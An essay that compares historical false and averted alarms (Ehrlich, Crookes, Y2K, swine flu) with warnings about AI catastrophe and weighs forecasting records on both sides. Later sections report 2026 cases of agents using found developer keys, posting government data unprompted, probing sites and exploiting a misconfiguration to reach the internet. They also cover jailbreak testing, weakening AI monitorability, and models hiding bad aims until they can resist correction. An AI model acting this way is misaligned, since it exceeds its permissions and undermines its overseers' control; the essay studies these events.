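| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

Overpopulation and famine are not on the list. The nearest case is southern corn leaf blight, a fungus that badly damaged the American maize crop in 1970. The US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant more maize the next year in case of another disaster. The fungus returned but did much less harm, probably because of the weather. The review therefore can't show whether Ehrlich's forecast was typical of alarms about food. It shows that sceptics had put many real dangers on their lists, including acid rain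 and damage to the ozone layer, which Ridley names too.

The number of false alarms is low largely because Hansen and Tickner count only those that led to regulation. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and frightened parents into refusing the vaccine, but they exclude it because no government restricted the vaccine. That definition makes sense for a study of regulation, but not for estimating how often warnings are true. If all eleven unregulated alarms count as false, the total rises to 15, against 28 real risks, which means 65% of the 43 warnings with a clear verdict were right. This count overstates the false alarms, since the eleven include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

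The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox disputed the count of real risks. His *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) responded to an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox argued that it labelled risks "real" without evidence of actual harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and ambiguous statistical links as proven causes. By such standards, he wrote, even a danger that does not exist could pass as real. He has a point, since the list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American regulators regard as generally safe. If half of the 28 "real" risks were false alarms, the share of correct warnings would fall from 65% to about a third.

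Even a third is far above Laplace's 1 in 22, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the review tested whether a risk existed, not whether it was as bad as people had feared. It counts acid rain as real because the rain harmed some high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, although most forests there showed no such damage. By this standard, a forecast of human extinction could count as right if some harm occurred but humanity survived. Governments also act slowly and demand evidence, as Hansen and Tickner point out, so weak alarms seldom lead to regulation. If governments had acted on every alarm, the review would probably have found many more than four mistakes.

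Base rates can also mislead people into believing a false warning, as happened with swine flu in 1976. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19. Health officials believed that every new strain had caused a major epidemic. The United States had also had epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968, each eleven years apart, so another seemed due. President Gerald Ford ordered a vaccination programme for the whole population, and about 40 million people received the vaccine.

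No epidemic followed, but the programme led to some deaths. The officials had chosen a sensible reference class and applied it correctly. If three earlier strains had all caused epidemics, Laplace's rule would have given a four in five chance of another. But three cases are very few, and people had noticed all three strains because they spread. Strains that infected a dozen people and died out would have left no record. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but others thought that would leave too little time to distribute it.

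### Can anyone recognise a sound warning?

A listener could look for features that distinguish good warnings, instead of counting past ones. Richard Clarke, who ran US counter-terrorism policy before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had warned about al-Qaeda, tried this with R. P. Eddy in *Warnings* (2017). They called people who give accurate warnings and go unheeded "Cassandras", after the woman in Greek myth who could see the future but whom nobody believed. Their examples include Ivor van Heerden, a scientist who used models of storm surges to show that the levees of New Orleans could not withstand a major hurricane, and Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who went to American regulators six times with evidence that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud.

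Clarke and Eddy drew up a checklist of 24 items, the "Cassandra Coefficient". The Washington Times (2017) quotes their description of its four parts, which cover the warning, the people who must act on it, the person who gives it and the critics. Clarke told Big Think that the person giving the warning matters most. Cassandras are recognised experts in the subject of their warning, work from data they have often collected themselves, and have typically never predicted a disaster before. They also feel personally responsible for making people listen, which can make them tiresome. Critics of a sound warning tend to dismiss it without showing what is wrong with the data. According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke found that Cassandras often say they asked other experts to prove them wrong and nobody could.

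These tests give a mixed but mostly poor result for *The Population Bomb*.

| Sign of a sound warning | Ehrlich in 1968 |
|---|---|
| Recognised expert in the subject | No. Smithsonian magazine describes an entomologist known to his peers for work on butterflies and plants |
| Works from their own data | Mostly not. He relied on other people's projections |
| No history of predicting disasters | Yes in 1968, but not later |
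| Critics do not answer the data | No. A study in 1967 had already projected enough spare grain |
| Feels a duty to warn | Yes |

This is less encouraging than it looks, because it is easy to rate Ehrlich poorly when we already know that he was wrong. Norman Borlaug, a leading wheat expert with decades of his own field data, also feared that population growth would overwhelm the food supply. A reader in 1970 who trusted only recognised experts would have rejected Ehrlich's timetable but accepted much of his worry.

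A more serious problem is how Clarke and Eddy found their cases. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke explains that the idea for the book came from noticing how often an investigation after a disaster finds an expert who had predicted it. He and Eddy therefore learned mainly what correct warners are like. A trait helps to identify a sound warning only if it is more common among people who turn out to be right than among those who turn out to be wrong. If 90% of correct warners feel a strong duty to speak, and so do 90% of mistaken ones, then, as in the bottom row of the earlier table, a listener can't use a sense of duty to tell them apart.

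A Pennsylvania Gazette reader made a related objection in a comment under the article. Someone could start a blog for every large city in the world and forecast an economic crash in each. A few forecasts would come true, but that would not make their author a genius. Investigators who visited only the cities that crashed would find an accurate warning for each one.

Several items on the checklist explain why people ignore a warning, but not whether it is true. Clarke and Eddy note that officials dismiss dangers that sound outlandish or have never happened before. Officials also dismiss false alarms for these reasons, usually correctly, so the fact that a warning was dismissed is not evidence that it is true.

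*Book review* (2018), a critical post by a professional investor, tests the checklist on the Madoff case. Only ten of the 24 items clearly supported the warnings about Madoff, and the post concludes that the checklist would have given these correct warnings fairly low priority. The investor also points out that thousands of competent people warn that one company or another is in trouble, and sees little to distinguish the successful warning about Citigroup in *Warnings* from the rest. *Book review* adds that *Warnings* gives little attention to failed warnings such as Y2K and the population bomb, and that its advice may not help anyone avoid similar mistakes.

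One of Clarke's endorsements illustrates the risk. The climate scientist James Hansen told Congress in 1988 that people were changing the climate, and he was right. Clarke and Eddy treat him as a likely Cassandra for his later warning that seas will rise much faster than most experts expect. This stretches their rule that Cassandras have never predicted a disaster before. Clarke said at MIT that the sea could rise by six to nine metres by 2050 or 2075. It now rises by roughly half a centimetre a year, and would have to rise about fifty times as fast from today to gain six metres by 2050. Although the forecast came from a distinguished expert with good data and a record of being right, at least the earlier of Clarke's two dates looks about as safe to reject as Ehrlich's.

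For AI, Clarke and Eddy chose Eliezer Yudkowsky as their possible Cassandra. In 2017 he fit two of their main tests poorly, since he had no formal training and nobody had data on a superhuman AI. Geoffrey Hinton fits better. He helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. But knowing how to build neural networks is different from knowing how they might cause a catastrophe, and nobody can have a record of correct forecasts about an event that has never happened.

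These tests are still useful for deciding which warnings to examine first. A listener can check whether the person giving the warning has studied the subject, and whether critics have answered the evidence or only mocked it. The answers don't show how likely the warning is to be true.

### Nobody survives to record a correct forecast

Sceptics are right that every forecast of human extinction has failed, but no historian could have found otherwise. If 1,000 planets each heard 20 warnings of extinction over the centuries, and every warning had a 10% chance of being right, people on about 122 planets would survive all 20. Their historians would report that every warning was a false alarm. Historians on all 1,000 planets would report the same thing if the warnings had no chance of being right, so they can't tell from the record of failure whether the danger was ever real.

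Philosophers disagree about whether survival still counts as evidence. Some argue that we learn nothing from being here, because we could not have observed anything else. John Leslie replied with the story of a prisoner whom fifty marksmen all miss. The prisoner would not be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. If Leslie is right, our survival favours the safe world over the dangerous one by about eight to one, because 1,000 planets survive in one case and 122 in the other. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then be 89% confident that the warnings were empty. On the first view, they should stay at 50%. I find Leslie's reasoning more convincing, but the disagreement is a good reason not to rely much on the count of failed extinction forecasts.

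The survivorship problem does not excuse Ehrlich, because it applies only to disasters that leave nobody, or almost nobody, to describe them. He predicted at least 200 million deaths in a world of about 3.5 billion people. That is roughly 6% of the population, and the other 94% could have reported the famine. Even the two billion deaths implied by his most extreme interview would have left well over a billion survivors. Governments can hide a famine for a time, as China's did, but demographers eventually discovered that one.

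Sceptics also have a good reply about extinction, based on the record of smaller disasters. Most kinds of disaster vary in size, and small ones are more common than large ones. If dangers able to kill everyone had been frequent, there should have been even more disasters that killed a tenth or a half of humanity, and the survivors would have recorded them. Some regional disasters were that severe, such as the plague that halved England's population. But the influenza of 1918–19 killed only 2 or 3% of the world's population, and nothing since has killed as much as a tenth. For famines and pandemics, which vary in size, this is evidence that extinction is unlikely in any given century.

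Near misses can also show that a danger was greater than we would infer from the death toll. Nobody has died in a nuclear war since 1945, but in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of incoming American missiles and correctly judged it to be a fault. People who warned of accidental nuclear war in the 1970s can cite that incident in their support. Ehrlich's defenders have no near miss on the scale he predicted, since the droughts of the 1960s and 1970s brought some countries close to famine but never the whole poor world at once.

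Whether such signs would come before an AI catastrophe depends on how the catastrophe would happen. If failures grow along with the systems' abilities, there should be many serious accidents before a catastrophic one, and several more years without them would be reassuring. Some people who warn of catastrophe expect instead that a system with the wrong aims would behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction. In that case, years without serious accidents would be much less reassuring, but sceptics could fairly ask what evidence would count against the theory.

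## Can those who warn about AI claim the Green Revolution as a precedent?

When someone brings up Ehrlich, people who warn about AI can answer that famine never came because breeders and governments took the danger seriously, and that an AI catastrophe may never come either if people act in time. This argument is partly sound, because a good warning can lead people to prevent what it describes, but anyone whose forecast has failed can make the same argument.

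### Forecasts that defeat themselves

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that a public prediction about people can change what they do, whereas predicting an eclipse has no effect on it. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer under capitalism. The prediction encouraged workers to organise, and Merton thought their unions had slowed the trend. In 1948 he described the opposite case, which he named the self-fulfilling prophecy. A false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to take out their money.

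Forecasters can often allow for how people will react to a forecast, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954. Suppose a disaster has an 80% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and every ten percentage points in a published forecast prompt enough precautions to cut the real chance by five points. A forecast of 80% would then be wrong because it would lower the chance to 40%, while a forecast of 53% would be right because it would lower the chance to 53%. It is simpler to make the forecast conditional and say that the chance is 80% if nobody acts.

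Without such a condition, "our warning worked" can excuse any failed prediction. In December 1954 a small group near Chicago waited for a flood that its leader, Dorothy Martin, had said would destroy much of the world. When no flood came, Martin announced that the group's faith had led God to call it off, according to the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues, who had joined the group to study it. Later researchers have disputed much else in the study, but the excuse illustrates the problem because no evidence could count against it.

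Three tests help tell an averted danger from an excuse of this kind. The danger must have been coming, at roughly the forecast size and time. The action must have been large and early enough to stop it. And the warning must have helped cause the action, or the people who gave it deserve no credit for the result.

### Crookes and the wheat shortage

William Crookes, the chemist who warned in 1898 that wheat would run short, gives people who warn about AI a better precedent than Ehrlich does. His *Address of the President before the British Association* set out his calculation. The bread-eating population had grown from 371 million in 1871 to 516.5 million. Farmers sowed about 163 million acres of wheat, and he thought they could find at most 100 million more. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, the new land would feed the growing population until 1931. After that, farmers would need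 higher yields, and therefore more nitrogen.

Crookes used wheat yields from a field at Rothamsted, an English research farm, to estimate how much nitrate farmers would need. The field had averaged 11.9 bushels an acre over thirteen years without fertiliser, and 36.4 over the next thirteen with plenty of sodium nitrate. He estimated that raising the world average to 20 bushels would take about 12 million tons of nitrate a year on top of what farmers already used. The only large source was a strip of desert in Chile, and he calculated that at this rate its deposits would last no more than four years.

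Crookes then proposed to prevent famine by making nitrate from air. He had shown that a strong electric current makes the nitrogen in air burn, which produces acids that chemists can turn into nitrate. He estimated that a ton would cost £26 with electricity from steam engines but £5 with water power from Niagara, compared with £7 10s for a ton from Chile. He therefore expected famine only if chemists failed to fix nitrogen (turn it into a form that plants can use), and he thought success so near that he told his audience "the future can take care of itself".

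Some people doubted him at once. Within days *The Spectator* compared the speech with the "sensational predictions" of the economist William Stanley Jevons, who had warned in 1865 that coal would run short. According to *Science and Food Supply* (1930), an article in *Nature*, John Lawes and Henry Gilbert did not share the speaker's anxiety either. They had run the Rothamsted trials, so they knew his evidence better than he did.

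The doubters were right about the date. By 1931 wheat prices had collapsed, and the US government held more than 200 million bushels that it had bought to support them. Crookes had thought it almost certain that the United States would need to import wheat within a generation. He had also played down western Canada, where farmers sowed about 1.3 million acres when he spoke. By 1931 Canada as a whole was sowing about 25 million. Very little of that prairie received manufactured nitrogen, so the new fertiliser cannot explain the glut. Armstrong, a chemist who had heard the speech in person, later called Crookes a "romancer" in a newspaper article, *Future Food Supply*.

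A wheat shortage would also have done less harm than Crookes claimed, because people can eat other grains. He dismissed maize, rice and rye partly because he believed wheat had made what he called "the great Caucasian race" superior to others, and much of his alarm was about that race losing its lead.

Crookes was right in the longer run that the world would need much more nitrogen fertilizer. The 12 million tons of nitrate he asked for contain about two million tons of nitrogen, and farmers now apply more than fifty times as much every year. Researchers estimate that manufactured nitrogen feeds between 30% and 50% of the people alive today. The short wheats of the 1960s would have been little use without it. If nobody had learned to fix nitrogen cheaply, the world would have run severely short of food at some point in the twentieth century, though several decades after his date of 1931.

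How much the speech contributed to the solution is less clear. The German chemist Fritz Haber succeeded in spring 1909 by a different route, combining nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia. KIT's *200 Years of Pioneering Spirit*, a history by the university where Haber worked, gives the conditions as 185 atmospheres and 600 to 900 degrees Celsius. Carl Bosch's team at the chemical company BASF ran tens of thousands of experiments to find a cheap, durable catalyst, and began production in 1913. Chemists had already been trying to fix nitrogen for years when Crookes gave his speech, as he told his audience. Germany had its own reasons to want a substitute for Chilean nitrate, which was expensive, came by sea and was used in explosives as well as fertiliser.

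The speech is more likely to have influenced Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian company that began making fertiliser in 1905 with cheap water power and an electric process like the one Crookes had described. Hydro's *1900*, the company's own account of its origins, says his speech fuelled the worries about food at the time. The company has a reason to present its founding as a rescue of mankind, but the two methods are similar enough to make some influence plausible. Haber's cheaper process later displaced the Norwegian one, so Crookes probably deserves more credit for encouraging the effort to make fertiliser than for the process that succeeded.

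### The Y2K repairs

The effect of the warning is much clearer with Y2K, the fault in programs that stored the year as two digits. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer engineer, publicised it in a 1993 magazine article, "Doomsday 2000", and within a few years governments and company boards were paying for repairs. They would hardly have rewritten old programs that still worked if nobody had warned them about the fault. The repairs were thorough enough that very little broke on 1 January 2000.

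People disagree about how much would have broken without the Y2K repairs. Steven Pinker argues that countries and small firms that did little also had little trouble, and his argument has some academic support. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever failed. For example, an office whose payroll program crashes on Monday can often have it running again by Thursday.

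But countries that did little used fewer old, custom-built programs, and they benefited from repairs made elsewhere. The makers of their standard software had already fixed it, and programmers were easy to hire in January 2000 because so few systems had failed in other countries. They would have had neither benefit if everyone had waited. Some of the faults that remained were serious. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received a wrong estimate of the chance that their baby had Down's syndrome. The repairs therefore probably prevented many failures, some of them costly or dangerous. There is no good evidence that they prevented a collapse of civilisation, which only the most extreme forecasters had expected.

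Y2K is in one way a discouraging comparison for people worried about AI, because programmers knew exactly what was wrong, how to repair it and when they had to finish. AI researchers know none of these things about controlling a system more capable than they are.

### Ehrlich's forecast and conditional warnings

| Warning | Was the danger coming? | Was the action enough? | Did the warning help to cause it? |
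|---|---|---|---|
| Crookes on wheat, 1898 | Not by 1931, but probably later | Yes | In part |
| Y2K, from 1993 | Many failures, probably not collapse | Yes | Yes |
| Ehrlich on famine, 1968 | Not on the scale he forecast | For the smaller danger, mostly | No |

Ehrlich's forecast fails the third test whichever account one accepts, because the breeding and the relief effort both came before his book. Pielke would say it fails the first test too. Ehrlich also can't use Merton's idea as a defence, since he had said that no crash programme could prevent the famines.

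People who warn about AI would do better to cite the officials and scientists of the 1940s and 1950s, whose fear of hunger helped take crop research from Mexico to Asia. They were vague about dates and mixed up hunger with communism, but they paid for work that reduced the danger they feared.

The best-known recent warning about AI is conditional, unlike Ehrlich's. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods and understanding. They want governments to agree on a ban. If governments do and everyone survives, that wouldn't refute the book's central claim, since nobody would have built such an AI, but it wouldn't be evidence for the claim either.

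A conditional forecast can also become an excuse. If a company builds a very capable system and nothing terrible happens, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that it was not really superintelligent, or that its makers had moved beyond today's methods. They could guard against this by saying now which abilities would count as superintelligence and how much the methods would have to change. Crookes set a good example by giving the tonnage of nitrate that would solve the problem and inviting his audience to judge his forecast in thirty years.

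The Green Revolution is also an awkward precedent for a ban, because Norman Borlaug succeeded through technical work that the pessimists had dismissed, not by prohibiting anything. His success supports those who want to spend much more on AI safety research better than it supports those who think such research cannot succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that controlling a superintelligent system is a much harder kind of problem than growing wheat.

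### Who gains from solving the problem?

Julian Simon stressed that rising food prices reward anyone who relieves a shortage. Even though foundations and governments paid for the Green Revolution's wheat, it spread because it raised farmers' incomes. With AI, the safer product may earn less. A company that delays a model for further tests loses sales to one that does not, and no automatic rise in prices rewards the delay.

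Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, repeats an example from The New Yorker. In 2017 OpenAI's policy adviser, Page Hedley, proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, kept asking how they could raise more money and "How do we win?" This is one person's memory of an argument he lost, but the incentive to raise money and win does exist.

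Sceptics reply that safety does pay, because business customers do not want an agent that breaks into things, and AI companies lose customers when their systems misbehave. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra is recent evidence for this. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks. The company's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", because OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

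Customers don't always leave, though. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes a week when former employees' warnings went viral and OpenAI faced questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. That same week, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because existing customers were using so much of its computing capacity.

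Losing customers is also a poor deterrent against a rare disaster, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a $500 billion company $10 billion, with a 1% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the company and cost the world $10 trillion. The release looks profitable to the company because its expected loss is only $5 billion, even though the world's expected loss is $100 billion. Governments can close some of this gap with liability laws, compulsory insurance or safety rules, and with public money for research, which is how the new wheat was developed.

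Rival governments have a similar problem. India and Pakistan went to war in 1965, the year both imported large amounts of Borlaug's wheat seed, but neither lost anything from the other's good harvest. A country that slows its AI companies down may fall behind, so slowing down is the remedy that rivals find hardest to share. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. The comparison with seed still holds for some remedies. If researchers found a cheap way to make AI systems reliably do what their makers intend, rivals could all adopt it. In the week he made that remark, Trump had also agreed with China's president to share information about AI dangers.

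### Can people learn from small failures?

Hunger builds up over months and is worse in some districts than others, which gives governments time to respond and other places a chance to learn. Breeders' mistakes also did limited damage. India tried a small shipment of seed before it bought a large one, and a variety that failed in one valley ruined only that valley's harvest. Even a very successful wheat spreads slowly, because a farmer gets back perhaps thirty times the seed sown and must wait a season for it, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a new AI model on the day it finishes training.

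So far, however, people have been able to learn from AI failures too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design better tests. Wheat breeders learned from their failures in much the same way. But OpenAI could recover from these failures, and recovery may not be possible after a failure in a much stronger system.

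Breeders can also correct a mistake in wheat without resistance, by pulling up the plants they don't want. The nearest thing to an opponent was rust, which kept evolving to infect varieties that had once been safe, so breeders have had to keep replacing them ever since. But rust evolves by chance and can't find out what breeders will plant next, whereas an AI system might be able to work out what its makers are testing for.

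Sceptics can fairly say that the failures of 2026 looked more like excessive zeal than rebellion. In one case that Condon reports, OpenAI's agents found public information on the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere without being told to. In another, agents found and used developer keys for a Department of Education system, but gathered only public data. Transluce, an independent evaluator, also said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the department's site, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. None of this proves that the agents had lasting aims of their own, but an agent that goes around restrictions to finish a task might, for the same reason, go around an attempt to stop it.

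### When the benefit and the danger come from the same research

Wheat research did not make famine more likely, at least in the short run, but in AI the trait that makes a system valuable can also make it dangerous. OpenAI found that persistence let its long-running model solve hard problems and also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted.

Safety research can have the same double effect. In 2017 researchers including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, helped develop a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. The method made later language models much better at following instructions, which helped make ChatGPT a commercial success and speed up the competition that Amodei had feared. Amodei later founded Anthropic, partly out of concern about safety, and it became another strong competitor to OpenAI. People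 who feared a race to build powerful AI helped to start one, so Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy describes this possibility better than his self-defeating one.

The closest parallel to AI in the history of food is Haber's process for making ammonia. BASF's plant had been running for less than a year when the First World War began, and the first large-scale use of the process was to make explosives for the German army. Crookes had listed "even the extinction of gunpowder" among the troubles that a shortage of nitrogen would bring. Still, making explosives did not stop the fertiliser from working, whereas the worry about AI is that the danger could destroy the benefit.

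Sceptics can respond with a strong argument that more capable AI can also help find the remedies. Companies already use one AI system to monitor another, and AI can look for security flaws faster than people can. This help is most useful where people can easily check the answer. A programmer can confirm that a flaw exists, just as a breeder can weigh a harvest. It is much harder to check an AI system's assessment that another system has the right aims, especially if both were trained in similar ways and might share the same fault.

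### Were remedies keeping pace in late 2026?

Some safeguards had clearly improved. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on its attempts to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time its experts needed rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The experts still got around the safeguards of every system they tested.

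The AI Security Institute's later findings were less encouraging. In October 2026 its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that rapid progress in AI had outpaced several practices for managing its risks, and that risks were now emerging while companies were still developing a model. In December its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI agents were weakening. Monitors, which are often AI systems themselves, read an agent's actions and written reasoning to stop it before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

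These results are consistent because jailbreak tests measure how well a company can stop people from misusing a model, whereas monitoring is meant to catch a model that misbehaves on its own. Companies got better at preventing misuse in 2025, but catching misbehaving models was becoming harder in 2026. Whether a catastrophe of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe happens depends mostly on catching those models.

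OpenAI's actions that autumn can support either side. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was pausing some work and rewriting its safety rules, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Anthropic said its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing what its agents had done on government websites over the summer. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, says the company later explained that a research model had exploited a misconfiguration to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, less than a week after announcing the pause, with tighter controls and no internet access.

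An optimist would call this trial and error working as it should, since OpenAI noticed a fault, stopped, and repaired it without any disaster. But the company took until September to disclose events from the summer, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That month two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. The repairs mostly made it harder for a model to get out, rather than giving it better aims. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, OpenAI described a full, evidence-based argument for the safety of a training run as "an aspirational north star".

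More people working on AI safety would help. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which 72% said safety research should have higher priority. Borlaug's programme had about twenty years of steady funding before India needed the seed, and nobody knows whether AI researchers have as long.

If no catastrophe has happened by 2040, people will probably argue about the warnings of the 2020s as they now argue about *The Population Bomb*. They can settle more of that argument if companies keep the right evidence now. Sealed tests could show what a model does with its safeguards removed, and so whether there was a danger to avert. Companies that skipped a precaution could be a comparison group, as unprepared firms were for Y2K. Internal records could show whether a company paused because of a public warning or because its own model had just got onto the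 internet.

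## How good is the forecasting record of those who fear AI and those who do not?

The people now arguing about AI have made forecasts about it, and some of these can now be checked. The results are better evidence about whom to believe on AI than Ehrlich's failure to predict India's wheat harvests, which is evidence about one biologist and one theory of the food supply.

### Have AI pessimists already cried wolf?

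At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything "from trains to electricity" would end the world. The journalist Kevin Roose, who chaired the discussion, said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. Guo was accusing people of panicking over technology in general, while Roose was describing the more specific complaint that people who fear AI have already raised false alarms about it.

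A blogger who shares the fear of AI tried to check both charges a month later. For the first, the blogger looked for credible predictions that trains, electricity, the Large Hadron Collider, the Y2K bug or civil nuclear power would end the world, and found hardly any. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers objected to overhead wires after one killed a lineman. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the collider because he thought it would create a black hole, but physicists agreed that it was safe, and there is no such agreement about AI. The search was informal, and for electricity it consisted of some web searches and a long exchange with a chatbot. It also left out Ehrlich, a well-known scientist whom many educated people believed.

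For the second charge, the blogger examined five public accusations of crying wolf and found that none cited a failed prediction. The blogger then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that events had since disproved. People replied with several candidates:

- A 2023 report by The Future Society, a think tank, put some models no larger than ones already in use into a class that could threaten humanity if seriously misaligned. It was proposing rules for such models and did not predict a disaster.
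- The protest group StopAI had reportedly said that any model above a similar size risked causing extinction, and later removed the claim from its website. The blogger could not confirm this but thought it the clearest case.
- OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 model in 2019. Its stated worry was misinformation and other misuse, which is far short of extinction.

The blogger concluded that the movement as a whole had not raised false alarms, but admitted that the method was weak. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, most followers already agreed with the blogger, and the criteria for a failed prediction were strict. Readers added another example, a popular account that had made a laboratory experiment sound like an AI's attempt to escape.

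The blogger missed better counterexamples. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out in 2022. That dated forecast of extinction failed, although it was not about AI. In 2014 Elon Musk wrote in an online comment that the risk of "something seriously dangerous" from AI was five years away, or ten at most, and that he was not crying wolf. The ten years ended a few weeks before Roose spoke, though Musk's wording was so vague that he could cite almost any accident as confirmation.

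The charge has some truth in it, but the known cases are few, and none resembles Ehrlich's flat forecast of hundreds of millions of deaths within a decade. However, the count is low partly because people such as Yudkowsky usually avoid naming dates, so their having few failed predictions is much weaker evidence of skill than it would be for a forecaster who had made many dated ones.

### What the sceptics predicted

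Sceptics have a forecasting record too. In his open letter of October 2026, Alexander listed three times that Steven Pinker had doubted that AI would get much better. The first was in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. The second was in 2022, in a debate about why GPT-3 failed at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two others on a table. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, and by his account Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum a year later. The third was in 2023, when Pinker noted that AI systems could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." By September 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize.

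An opponent chose these three examples, and Pinker attached no dates to them. Most of them would not count as failed predictions under the blogger's strict standard for pessimists either. Doubting that improvement will be exponential is different from saying that it will stop. But all three erred in the same direction, and Pinker kept his view after the first two turned out badly.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a sceptical forecast that is easier to score. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, and said AI enthusiasm looked to him like "mass hysteria". After ChatGPT earned a D on his labour economics midterm in early 2023, he bet the researcher Matthew Barnett that AI would not do well on his exams by January 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm, and Caplan acknowledged that the promised advance had arrived. His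 base rate may have been roughly right for new technologies in general, but it was a poor guide to this one, and Barnett, who studied trends in AI, had better information.

In his November reply, Pinker challenges the pessimists' dates by pointing out that 2027, which *AI 2027* had called the most likely year, was then about six weeks away. He adds that Alexander's one-in-five odds of extinction are higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The comparison is a good way to show how large Alexander's estimate is. The remark about 2027 is less fair, because *AI 2027* gave that year for human-level AI, and its scenario puts the killing in 2030.

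### The tournament of 2022

Single quotations are a poor way to compare two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies long-range prediction, ran a fairer comparison from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. It recruited 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 specialists in AI and other dangers. They worked in teams, argued, and wrote down their reasons. Hadshar reports the median forecasts about AI. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.

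| Median forecast, 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Even so, both groups put AI first when the institute asked where an extra $10,000 for preventing such disasters should go.

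The institute could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts made in 2022, so for the distant questions it gave participants credit for predicting what the others would say. In both groups, the people who did this best gave lower chances of extinction, 0.24% among the specialists and 0.088% among the superforecasters. This is weak evidence for the sceptics, because only five specialists were in that top fifth. Also, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community who often discuss forecasts together.

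By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the progress that AI actually made:

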